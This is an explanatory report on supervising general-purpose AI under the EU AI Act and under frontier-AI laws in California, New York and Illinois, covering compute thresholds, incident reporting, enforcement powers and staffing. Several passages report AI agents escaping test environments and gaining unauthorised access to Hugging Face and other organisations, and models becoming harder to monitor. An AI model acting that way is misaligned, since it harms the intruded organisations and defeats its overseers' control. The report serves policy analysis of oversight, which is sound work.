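# Regulating general-purpose AI: supervisory tools, systemic-risk monitoring and coordination among regulators

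## What a regulator of general-purpose AI has to do, and why speed is a problem

A general-purpose AI model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 or Google's Gemini, can perform many different tasks, and companies can build it into many different products. A handful of companies, called frontier developers, train the most capable models, and many more businesses use those models in their own products. Most technology regulation is designed for a product with a known use or an industry with a known regulator, and these models have neither. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has a separate chapter on them.

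### One model, many uses

The Act's definition, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, covers a model that "displays significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently and can be built into a variety of other systems. A model is one part of a system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that at its launch combined the model GPT-3.5 with an interface and other ordinary software. The Act also distinguishes between the companies along the supply chain. If a hospital buys a program for summarising doctors' notes, the hospital is the deployer and the firm that sells the program is a downstream provider. The model's provider is the company that trained the underlying language model, and it may never have heard of the hospital.

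Ordinary product regulation starts from a product's purpose. A program that classifies tumours on scans has one job, so a regulator can define good performance and check for it. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) describes a check in which developers hold back some data with known answers, run the program on it and count the errors. Another evaluator with the same data should get the same count. A general-purpose language model learns mostly by predicting missing words, which is not what people use it for. Evaluators therefore test broad abilities such as reasoning, often with multiple-choice questions, and the results may reveal rather little about how the model will perform in a clinic or a loan office.

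Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Regulating Multifunctionality*, compare a general-purpose AI model to a Swiss army knife. Many rules about knives depend on how the knife is used. Airlines keep knives out of the cabin, surgeons need a licence, and the criminal law deals with stabbings. Wang and colleagues want AI rules to work in much the same way. A model that screens job applicants may discriminate, one that drafts for a lawyer may invent cases or leak client secrets, and one that helps a programmer may leave security holes in the code. At the level of the model, these uses share little more than technical properties such as its size, so rules for the model itself are, in their phrase, "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

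For lending, hiring and medicine this is a strong argument, since those fields already have regulators. It is weaker for harms that belong to no field. No banking or hospital regulator is in a position to notice that a model can help someone make a biological weapon. Some risks also arise inside the developer, before there is any use to regulate. A thief may copy the model, or the model may behave in ways its developer cannot control during testing. The AI Act covers only part of that period. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models in research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and a recital (an explanatory passage) exempts some purely internal uses, though it treats the most capable models more strictly. But the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* explains that providers must notify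 the Commission once they know that they are developing one of the most advanced models.

### Five jobs

Suppose a company is about to release a model that might be able to talk a novice through making a dangerous virus. Somebody must already have decided how much help is too much. Somebody outside the company has to know that the model exists and what the company's own tests found, and be able to run tests that the company did not design. If the results are bad, an authority needs the legal power to make the company wait, fix the model or withdraw it. Whoever finds the problem needs to tell health and security agencies, and probably other governments.

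Any design for regulating these models therefore has to assign five jobs: setting standards, obtaining information, testing, intervening, and coordinating with other authorities. One body can do all five, or several can share them. In the EU, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for providers of general-purpose models, while national authorities police many of the systems that other firms build on them. So a complaint about a chatbot may go to one authority when the fault lies in a model that another oversees.

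In practice, a regulator needs to obtain information early, because its other jobs depend on it. It can send an information request, a formal demand for documents or answers. The law can also require companies to file an incident report within a set time when a model has caused or nearly caused serious harm. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) recommends both reporting duties and powers to investigate. It suggests that developers might have to submit a safety case, a reasoned argument with evidence that a system is safe enough, before they deploy a new frontier model. It also proposes that independent evaluators test for dangerous capabilities and check companies' claims about themselves. These heavier requirements would apply only to frontier developers, with lighter rules for the vast majority of AI systems.

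All this relies on supervision, the continuing oversight of a company by officials who can demand information and use judgement. Supervision is different from writing rules or punishing breaches, and banking offers some evidence that the difference matters. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, considered why similar regulation had produced different results in different countries during the financial crisis of 2007–09. Its *Systemic risk* (2010) attributes the relative resilience of Australian and Canadian banks partly to differences in how rigorously countries implemented the regulation, but also to many other factors, including the structure of the banking systems. The comparison therefore supports supervision without measuring how much it contributes.

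### Systemic risk in AI and in finance

The AI Act puts extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", a phrase whose older meaning in finance is easy to confuse with the Act's.

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale through the products built on the model. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives as examples models that make chemical or biological weapons easier to develop, autonomous models that escape control, and large-scale disinformation.

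To identify these models, the EU AI Act uses a training-compute threshold, an amount of computation above which extra duties apply. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one step of arithmetic. Under *Article 51*, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A much lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, helps to decide whether a language model counts as general-purpose at all, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*.

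A common rule of thumb shows what the numbers mean. Training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) per token (a word or piece of a word) of training text:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta trained the largest version of Llama 2, a 2023 model with 70 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens. That works out to about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, well over the lower threshold and about a twelfth of the upper one.

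Compute is attractive as a measure because a company can estimate it before training has finished, but it may not track danger well. Under a recital of the EU AI Act, thresholds should be "strong predictors" of capability and systemic risk, while Wang and colleagues call such technical features poor proxies for the many harms that different uses can cause. The Commission accepts that a model below the threshold may pose systemic risk because of its reach or the tools around it. The choice of number is also partly a matter of judgement. Smith, Stanley and colleagues (2024), in *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk*, point out that a US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, set its threshold at 10^26, ten times higher than the EU's.

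In finance, systemic risk means a risk to the whole system and not only to one firm. When Bankhaus Herstatt, a medium-sized German bank, failed in 1974, other banks were waiting for payments from it, so its failure threatened institutions that were otherwise sound. Under the AI Act, a risk can be systemic without such connections between companies, because one sufficiently capable model in the wrong hands could be enough. A hidden flaw in a model that hundreds of hospitals and banks rely on would probably be a systemic risk in both senses.

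Financial authorities distinguish between supervising firms and monitoring the system. Microprudential supervision tries to keep individual institutions sound, for instance by checking that a bank has enough capital to absorb losses on its loans. Macroprudential monitoring looks for risks that build up across the system. Crockett (2000), in *Marrying the micro- and macro-prudential dimensions of financial stability*, gave the example of a recession, when it is sensible for any one bank to tighten its lending, but if every bank does so, the economy weakens further and their existing loans get worse. An examiner reviewing the banks one by one could approve of each decision. Borio (2014), in *Macroprudential frameworks*, likened purely microprudential rules to a speed limit that is the same for trucks and cars, whatever the traffic.

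A microprudential regulator of AI would ask whether one developer's safeguards are good enough. A macroprudential regulator might ask how many hospitals depend on the same model, which it could not learn from any single developer's records.

### The pacing problem

Lawyers use the term "pacing problem" for law's tendency to change more slowly than the technology it governs. The AI Act is a well-documented example.

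When the Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021, the best-known language model was OpenAI's GPT-3, which few people outside the field had used. The proposal sorted AI systems by use into risk categories, from banned to minimal. As Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) explain in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, a model without a specific purpose cannot be assigned to a category this way. The draft had no provisions on general-purpose AI. According to Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk*, the first calls to regulate such models came in August 2021, and Slovenia, which then chaired the Council of member states, added an article on them shortly afterwards.

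OpenAI released ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5, on 30 November 2022. Six days later the Council approved its version of the Act, which had a new section on general-purpose AI, according to Perkins Coie's *The Latest on the EU’s Proposed Artificial Intelligence Act*. Legislators were therefore already paying some attention to general-purpose AI, but Gstrein and colleagues report that ChatGPT's popularity surprised them. It had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023. General-purpose AI became one of the most disputed parts of the negotiation, which ended in December 2023 after a 36-hour session.

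The Act came into force on 1 August 2024. Smith and colleagues report that, according to the European Commission, GPT-4 and possibly Gemini were then above the 10^25 training-compute threshold. The duties on model providers began a year later, on 2 August 2025, according to the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. By then the frontier included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which can work through a problem at length before they answer. Part of that ability comes from computation during use, which the threshold does not count.

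Enforcement of the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, more than five years after the Act was proposed. By then, the leading models could act as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that days earlier, an agent running on two OpenAI models had compromised Hugging Face, an American platform for AI developers. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

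The AI Act also shows that legislating sooner can cause problems. The 2021 proposal defined AI partly through a list of programming techniques, which both Parliament and Council removed. Had the Act passed quickly in its original form, it would have had no chapter for companies that train models such as GPT-4. Its rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and education, kept an early fixed date of August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed to comply were not ready. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, also mentions delays in naming national authorities. The EU had to amend the Act to postpone those rules to December 2027 and August 2028. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the amendment was published on 24 July 2026, nine days before the original deadline.

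Waiting also carries risks, as the Hugging Face incident illustrates. When the intrusion happened, the Commission could not open a formal investigation under the rules for model providers. Its staff had been receiving information from providers and discussing compliance with them for a year, but it could not compel anyone. There is no evidence that the power to fine OpenAI would have prevented the intrusion. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a campaigning research group, told Soares that regulators should not neglect biological risks or loss of control merely because no visible "warning shot" has occurred. Regulators who wait for evidence of harms that large may not get it until the harms occur.

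In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a survey of experts on European AI policy, one respondent said the claim that law must lag behind technology is an old argument and "not universally true", because a law can set out what society expects of any technology without naming a particular one. A duty to keep risks acceptable, for example, still applies when a new model appears. But somebody has to decide what is acceptable for that model, so the delay may move from the legislature to the regulator. The usual objection to regulating early is that it hinders innovation. In the same survey, 46% of the experts thought the EU's approach was unlikely to do this, and 19% thought it was likely. These figures are forecasts, not measurements of the effect on companies.

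If there is no right moment for a single, final law, much depends on what happens after it passes. Four questions are worth asking of any design:

- Who learns what, and when? An authority that hears of a dangerous capability after release has fewer options than one that hears during training.
- Who can act on the information, and can they stop a release or only fine the company later?
- Who pays? A regulator on a public budget may struggle to hire people who understand the models, while one that lives on industry fees is more exposed to capture, the tendency to serve the firms it oversees instead of the public.
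- How do the rules change? The Commission can adjust the AI Act's compute threshold by a delegated act, a measure that does not require a new law, whereas moving the high-risk deadlines took a proposal, a negotiation and votes in two institutions, about nine months in all.

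## The European Union's AI Office and its powers over model providers

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and has no separate legal existence, so any power the AI Act gives the Office belongs to the Commission. Central banks and data-protection authorities work at some distance from politicians, but the Commission, which would fine an American AI company, also negotiates with the US government on trade.

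### From the threshold to the model report

A provider should notify the regulator well before it has a product to sell. This is possible because the EU AI Act uses training compute alone to presume that a model has high-impact capabilities, with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on roughly 15 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Anyone who knew the parameter and token counts before training began could have predicted that the model would easily pass the threshold.

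Article 52 of the EU's AI Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition for being classified as a systemic risk, or after "it becomes known that it will be met". The provider can argue in the notification that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the classification stands if the Commission finds the argument insufficient. The Commission can also designate a model without a notification from its provider. It must publish a list of the models with systemic risk, leaving out trade secrets.

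Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model, with or without systemic risk. The provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give this to the AI Office on request. It must also give firms that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law and must publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties, unless the model has systemic risk.

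Article 55 adds more demanding duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from the models' development, release or use. They must protect the models and their hardware against intruders and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay".

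None of this specifies how much testing is enough or how many days count as undue delay. Independent experts drafted the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* in 2025 to try to fill those gaps, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), applies only to models with systemic risk. According to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, a company that has signed the code must send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before it places a model on the market. The report describes the model, the company's assessment of its systemic risks and what the company has done about them. The company does not need the AI Office to approve the report before releasing the model.

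The code also sets deadlines for incident reports. According to the law firm BCLP, a provider has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. ALLAI notes that the infrastructure deadline runs from when the company becomes aware of the incident, and that a reasonable suspicion that its model was the cause is enough. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, puts the full range of deadlines at 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. After the initial report, the provider must send an update every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. It must also check the press, research papers and incident databases for incidents it has missed, and give users and downstream developers a way to report them.

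Article 55 of the AI Act contains no number of days, although BCLP attributes these time limits to the Act. They bind a company only through the code, which is voluntary to sign. Soares lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. A provider that doesn't sign has the same legal duties, but it must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of meeting them. According to the Commission's guidelines, cited in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), signatories will receive greater trust, and other providers can expect more information requests.

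The law firm Latham & Watkins points out that the code leaves even signatories room to interpret the criteria for reporting serious incidents. A company that is unsure whether an event qualifies makes the first decision itself, and if it decides not to report, the AI Office may never learn that the case was in doubt.

### The escalation ladder

If a report looks inadequate, the Commission's usual next step is a technical compliance dialogue, in which its staff and the provider go through how the company assesses and reduces systemic risks. A company does not break the law by being unhelpful in a dialogue. The Commission has held these dialogues since August 2025. It calls them "a first tool of choice" and expected to intensify them after it gained formal powers in August 2026.

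Article 91 of the AI Act allows the Commission to demand the documents that providers must keep under Articles 53 and 55, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider can also be fined for ignoring the request. Lawyers may reply on the provider's behalf, but the provider remains responsible for what they send.

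Documents show what a company chose to test and write down. To find out more, the Commission can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, either when the information already gathered is not enough to assess compliance or when it wants to investigate systemic risk at EU level. It must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

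The Act mentions access to a model through an API (the interface programmers use) or other technical means, and access to source code. The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted less than two weeks before the Commission's powers began, goes much further. Evaluators may ask for the model's weights (the numbers produced by training) and for the ability to inspect and alter the system while it runs. Their access may extend to every level that the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company stop logging what the evaluators do. This matters because a company that knew the test questions could prepare its model for them.

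The Commission may have more trouble finding evaluators than getting access to models. When judging an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. This is a sensible precaution, but people who can test frontier models often learned how by working for the companies that make them. Christoph described the pool of qualified evaluators as thin.

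Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to comply with its basic duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The power to demand compliance refers to Articles 53 and 54 (Article 54 makes providers from outside the EU appoint a representative there), but not to the systemic-risk duties in Article 55. The power to demand that a provider reduce a systemic risk applies when an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Oddly, a literal reading would require the Commission to test a model before ordering better safeguards, but not before restricting its sale.

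A provider can avoid such an order by proposing commitments during a structured dialogue, the formal conversation that can precede each of these steps. The Commission can then make the commitments binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, under which companies often settle a case by promising to change their behaviour, without any finding that they broke the rules. This is attractive to a small regulator because the company does much of the work of designing the solution. The risk is that the company also knows far better than the regulator whether the solution will work.

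Working through the enforcement steps takes time, and a dangerous model could be in wide use before the Commission reached the strongest measures. Where there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures on a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the Act. These can include keeping a model off the market. This is the closest the regime comes to a power to stop a release, and it depends on the Commission knowing enough, early enough, to make that finding. Articles 91 to 93 of the Act do not mention interim orders, so a company that received one might well challenge it in court.

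### What a fine could amount to

The Commission can fine a provider that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently. *Article 101* sets the ceiling:

maximum fine = 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million, whichever is higher

The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the fixed sum applies, so a start-up with sales of €50 million could in theory be fined 30% of them. For larger companies, the percentage applies. Alphabet, Google's parent, reported revenue of just over $400 billion for 2025, and 3% of that is about $12 billion. The calculation uses all of Alphabet's sales, including advertising, not only those from Gemini.

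Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for companies that refuse information or access to a model, which appears to be a mistake. Article 101 sets the same ceiling, 3% of turnover or €15 million, for breaching the Act's substantive rules, failing to answer an information request, giving misleading answers, disobeying a required measure and refusing access for an evaluation. The lower figures appear in Article 99, as the ceiling for misleading national authorities. The difference matters because a lower fine for withholding information would give a company with something to hide a reason to withhold it.

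These are maximum amounts. The Commission must consider how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted and any commitments the company has made, including under the code. Before imposing a fine, it must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages plus annexes. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each formal step, even an information request, restarts the five-year period, up to a limit of ten years excluding time in court, so companies could be fined in the 2030s for their 2026 models.

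### The Scientific Panel's alert

The Act created a Scientific Panel to help notice problems early, which makes all these powers more effective. The panel has 60 independent experts, whom the European Commission appoints for renewable two-year terms, with no more than three nationals of any country. Their specialities include cyber offence, risk assessment and compute measurement, and most work at universities. Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter, are members.

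The panel's main instrument is the "qualified alert", which it can send to the AI Office under *Article 90* if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The panel must give the facts and its reasons, and name a contact at the provider. At least a simple majority of the members must agree, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), so with 60 members an alert needs 31 votes. The AI Office must provide a secure channel for sending alerts.

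An alert from the panel can prompt an evaluation, and the Commission can use it as grounds for designating a model below the compute threshold. But the Commission does not have to act on an alert. The panel has no investigators and cannot question a company directly. If it needs information, it can ask the Commission to send a request, but it must show why the information is necessary.

The alert fits the Act's sense of systemic risk much better than the financial sense, because it suits a case in which one model is dangerous in itself. If several companies' models share a weakness because they learned from similar data, each model might pose no remarkable risk on its own, and there is no single provider whose contact the panel could name. The alert procedure is then of little help, though the panel could still discuss the problem and advise the AI Office.

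The panel does not seem to have used the procedure so far. On 9 October 2026 it held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of models, whether models are becoming harder to monitor, and AI that improves itself. The Commission's page about the panel, last updated on 5 November, lists the meeting but no alert. By then the AI Office already knew about the incidents, so an alert would have added the panel's authority more than new facts. A better test of the procedure will come when the experts are worried about something the press has not yet reported.

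### The first enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes them from the providers' perspective in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He found that the supervisors had been very cooperative until August, but now expected companies to have checked whether their models fell under the rules, written the documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the code or found another way to comply. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

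The document was titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company can decline to answer a simple request without a penalty, but model providers have no such choice under Articles 91 and 101. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and downstream providers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to help with testing. In May, Christoph had recommended a similar approach, in which the regulator begins with routine questions to providers, because companies will expect to hear from it only after a failure if it waits for one.

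By August, there were already incidents for the AI Office to ask about. An OpenAI agent had broken into Hugging Face during a test, and in other tests that summer an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies disclosed the incidents themselves and voluntarily gave the AI Office documents.

On 14 October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. According to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had judged the voluntary documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, confirmed the same day that requests had gone out on security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models, but did not name the recipients. Five days earlier, she had told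 the Scientific Panel that the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models worldwide, according to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026). One question was whether companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

The Commission asked further questions in November. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a report on them by Maximilian Henning of the news site Rapporteur, based on a Commission spokesperson's account. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The first question shows that the regulator still depended on the two companies to tell it the number of incidents, three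 months after gaining its powers and four months after OpenAI's disclosure.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, and that these might open that month or be delayed until January. It also quotes a Commission spokesperson, who said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not opened proceedings when the article appeared on 6 December.

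Under the implementing regulation, the Commission can request information, evaluate a model and demand measures without opening formal proceedings. Opening them would allow it to pursue a fine and would give the company the right to see the file and answer the findings. By evaluating the models, the Commission might learn more about whether the companies can now contain them, and it could start an evaluation before January.

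### Does the research exemption cover the incidents?

The Commission must show that the Act applied to the breaches before it can fine anyone for them. Several lawyers doubt that it did, because both incidents happened during testing. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, identifies two provisions that support them. Article 3(63) excludes research models from the definition of a general-purpose AI model, and Article 2(8) exempts research and development from the Act until a model reaches the market. On this reading, the Act regulates what companies sell, and accidents during development fall under other laws, such as those against computer intrusion.

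The Commission's best argument that the Act covers models under development is probably the wording of Article 55, which requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from "the development" of a model, as well as from its release and use. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 52 also offers some support, since a duty to notify the Commission long before release would be strange if the Act did not cover models at that stage.

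It is unclear when the duty in Article 55 begins. It could apply throughout the development of any model that will have systemic risk. Or it could begin only when a company puts the model on the market, and then require the company to look back at risks that arose during development, such as a flaw introduced by training. The second reading gives the word "development" a purpose and preserves the research exemption. It would also let a company keep its most dangerous model in the laboratory indefinitely without having to give the AI Office a risk assessment. That may be what the text means, but it is an uncomfortable result for a law that treats loss of control as a systemic risk.

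Part of the dispute may depend on whether either agent used a model that the company had already released. Companies test such models too, but the exemption protects models only before they are placed on the market, so the defence looks much weaker for a released model. Internal use can also matter, because the European Commission's *General FAQ* includes models that a company uses for internal processes if those processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights in the EU. This may be one reason the Commission asked where the incidents had touched the EU.

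The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. The OpenAI agent acted in the real world when it broke into Hugging Face's computers, but it got there by escaping from its test environment, so a court might be reluctant to treat the break-in as real-world testing.

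The Commission has a stronger legal basis for requesting information than for imposing penalties. OpenAI and Anthropic both have other models on the European market, so they are providers regardless of the status of the models in the tests, and their methods for containing and monitoring models are relevant to those products too. If either company gave a misleading answer, the Commission could try to fine it for that without first establishing that the research exemption does not apply. A ruling against the Commission on the exemption would still be a setback, because it would confirm that the AI Office can supervise a frontier developer's products but cannot regulate the part of the business where some of the most serious risks arise a few months earlier.

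### Providers' declarations, staff and dialogue

The incidents also drew attention to how much the regime relies on companies' own statements. A provider estimates its training compute, decides whether to notify, tests its model, writes the model report and judges whether an incident is serious. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, the think tanks The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, asked EU leaders to build the capacity to check claims about matters such as compute and test results. They also want the Commission to follow its information requests with its stronger powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

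Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) reach a similar view from a legal analysis of the Act in *Regulating AI Agents*. They argue that rules that depend on disclosure by providers work poorly when several companies share responsibility for what an agent does. The model's developer may not know which tools a customer has connected to it, and the customer may not know how the model behaves with those tools. They also think that occasional checks are poorly suited to agents, which change between checks. Gardhouse and Oueslati both work at The Future Society, so the article and the letter are not independent of each other. But the Commission's experience in October supports the basic complaint, since the AI Office found that what the companies had volunteered was not enough.

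The AI Office needs staff to check claims. A Commission official told Soares that it had 145 staff in July 2026, with 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The rest have other tasks, and the recent amendments to the Act added to the office's work, including supervision of many AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model. According to Christoph, Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Even if all of them went to the compliance and safety teams, those teams would have 110 staff, some of whom would be doing work other than supervising general-purpose models.

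It is hard to say whether 160 staff is the right number, because Pour Demain campaigns for stronger enforcement and nobody has run a regulator of this kind long enough to know what it needs. Skill matters as well as headcount, and the AI Office has to recruit people who could work for the companies it supervises. Because Chloé Touzet of SaferAI counts only about 35 people on enforcement, she wants them to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models.

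The shortage of staff is also an argument for the Commission's preference for dialogue. A formal case occupies lawyers for months, and a company that expects a fine will have its own lawyers review every answer. In a technical conversation, an engineer can explain why a test failed and agree to run a better one the following week. The Commission maintains that the dialogues have helped providers improve their practices, and that most of the relevant companies have signed the code and are implementing it. It keeps its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. But the dialogues are confidential, so outsiders cannot know whether they have led a company to delay a model or fix a serious flaw, or whether the Commission is being patient or is reluctant to act.

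The Commission may be reluctant to enforce the rules against the leading model providers, most of which are American. Soares reports that after the Commission announced a fine of €890 million for Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". But the Commission went ahead with that fine, and its record with the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, suggests that a slow start does not necessarily indicate reluctance. Christoph recalls that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of gaining its powers under that act, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. None of these early cases produced a fine in the first year, but he thinks the platforms began to take the law more seriously once the Commission started asking questions.

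Touzet expects the first three to six months of enforcement to "set the tone for years". Enforcement begins on 2 August 2026, so proceedings delayed until January 2027 would still open within that period, but near its end.

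## State laws in California, New York and Illinois: disclosure and incident reports

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier developers, and all three rely on disclosure. A company must write, publish and follow its own safety framework, which sets out how it tests for dangerous capabilities and what it will do if it finds them. It must also publish a report on the risks when it releases a model, and notify the state of serious incidents. No official approves the framework or the model, but the state can sue a company that violates its own framework, fails to report an incident or misleads the public.

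California adopted this approach after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. That bill, by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. Newsom also asked a group of experts for new principles. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also changed before it reached its final form. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). It replaced the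 original text with one that follows California's closely, often word for word. Illinois enacted the third law on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) points out that this law went further than the other two by requiring a yearly audit by an outside firm.

### Which companies, and what they publish

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* share most of their definitions. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The largest Llama 3.1 model exceeds the EU threshold but falls well short of the states' threshold. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward),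 so a company cannot stay below the threshold by splitting the work into stages. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training such a model, before it has a product to sell.

Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must publish a basic report on each model and tell the state about incidents. But the main civil penalties in all three laws apply only to large developers, so it is unclear what would happen to a smaller one that ignored these duties.

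The laws deal with "catastrophic risk", which is much narrower than the AI Act's systemic risk. It means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Large-scale disinformation, one of the European Commission's examples of systemic risk, does not count unless it leads to harm of this kind.

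A large developer's framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics, including the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, the safeguards those thresholds trigger, the protection of model weights and the use of outside evaluators. A company could arguably meet the last requirement by explaining that it seldom uses outside evaluators. New York's wording is a little stricter because the company must describe "in detail" how it "handles" these topics, which gives officials a firmer basis for objecting to a vague document.

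A developer must publish its report on each new model no later than it releases the model. A large developer must also summarise its risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. It can redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but must keep the full version for five years. New York's original bill would have let the state attorney general read an unredacted safety plan, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The amended act does not give the attorney general that right.

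Large developers must also send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. This requirement covers part of the period that the AI Act's research exemption may prevent the Commission from supervising. The summaries are not public. An analysis for the California Legislature lists their removal from the public disclosure requirements among the late changes to SB 53, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The state receives only a summary of what the company chose to assess, which is much less than the supervision of internal use that some people propose.

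| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency; Attorney General |
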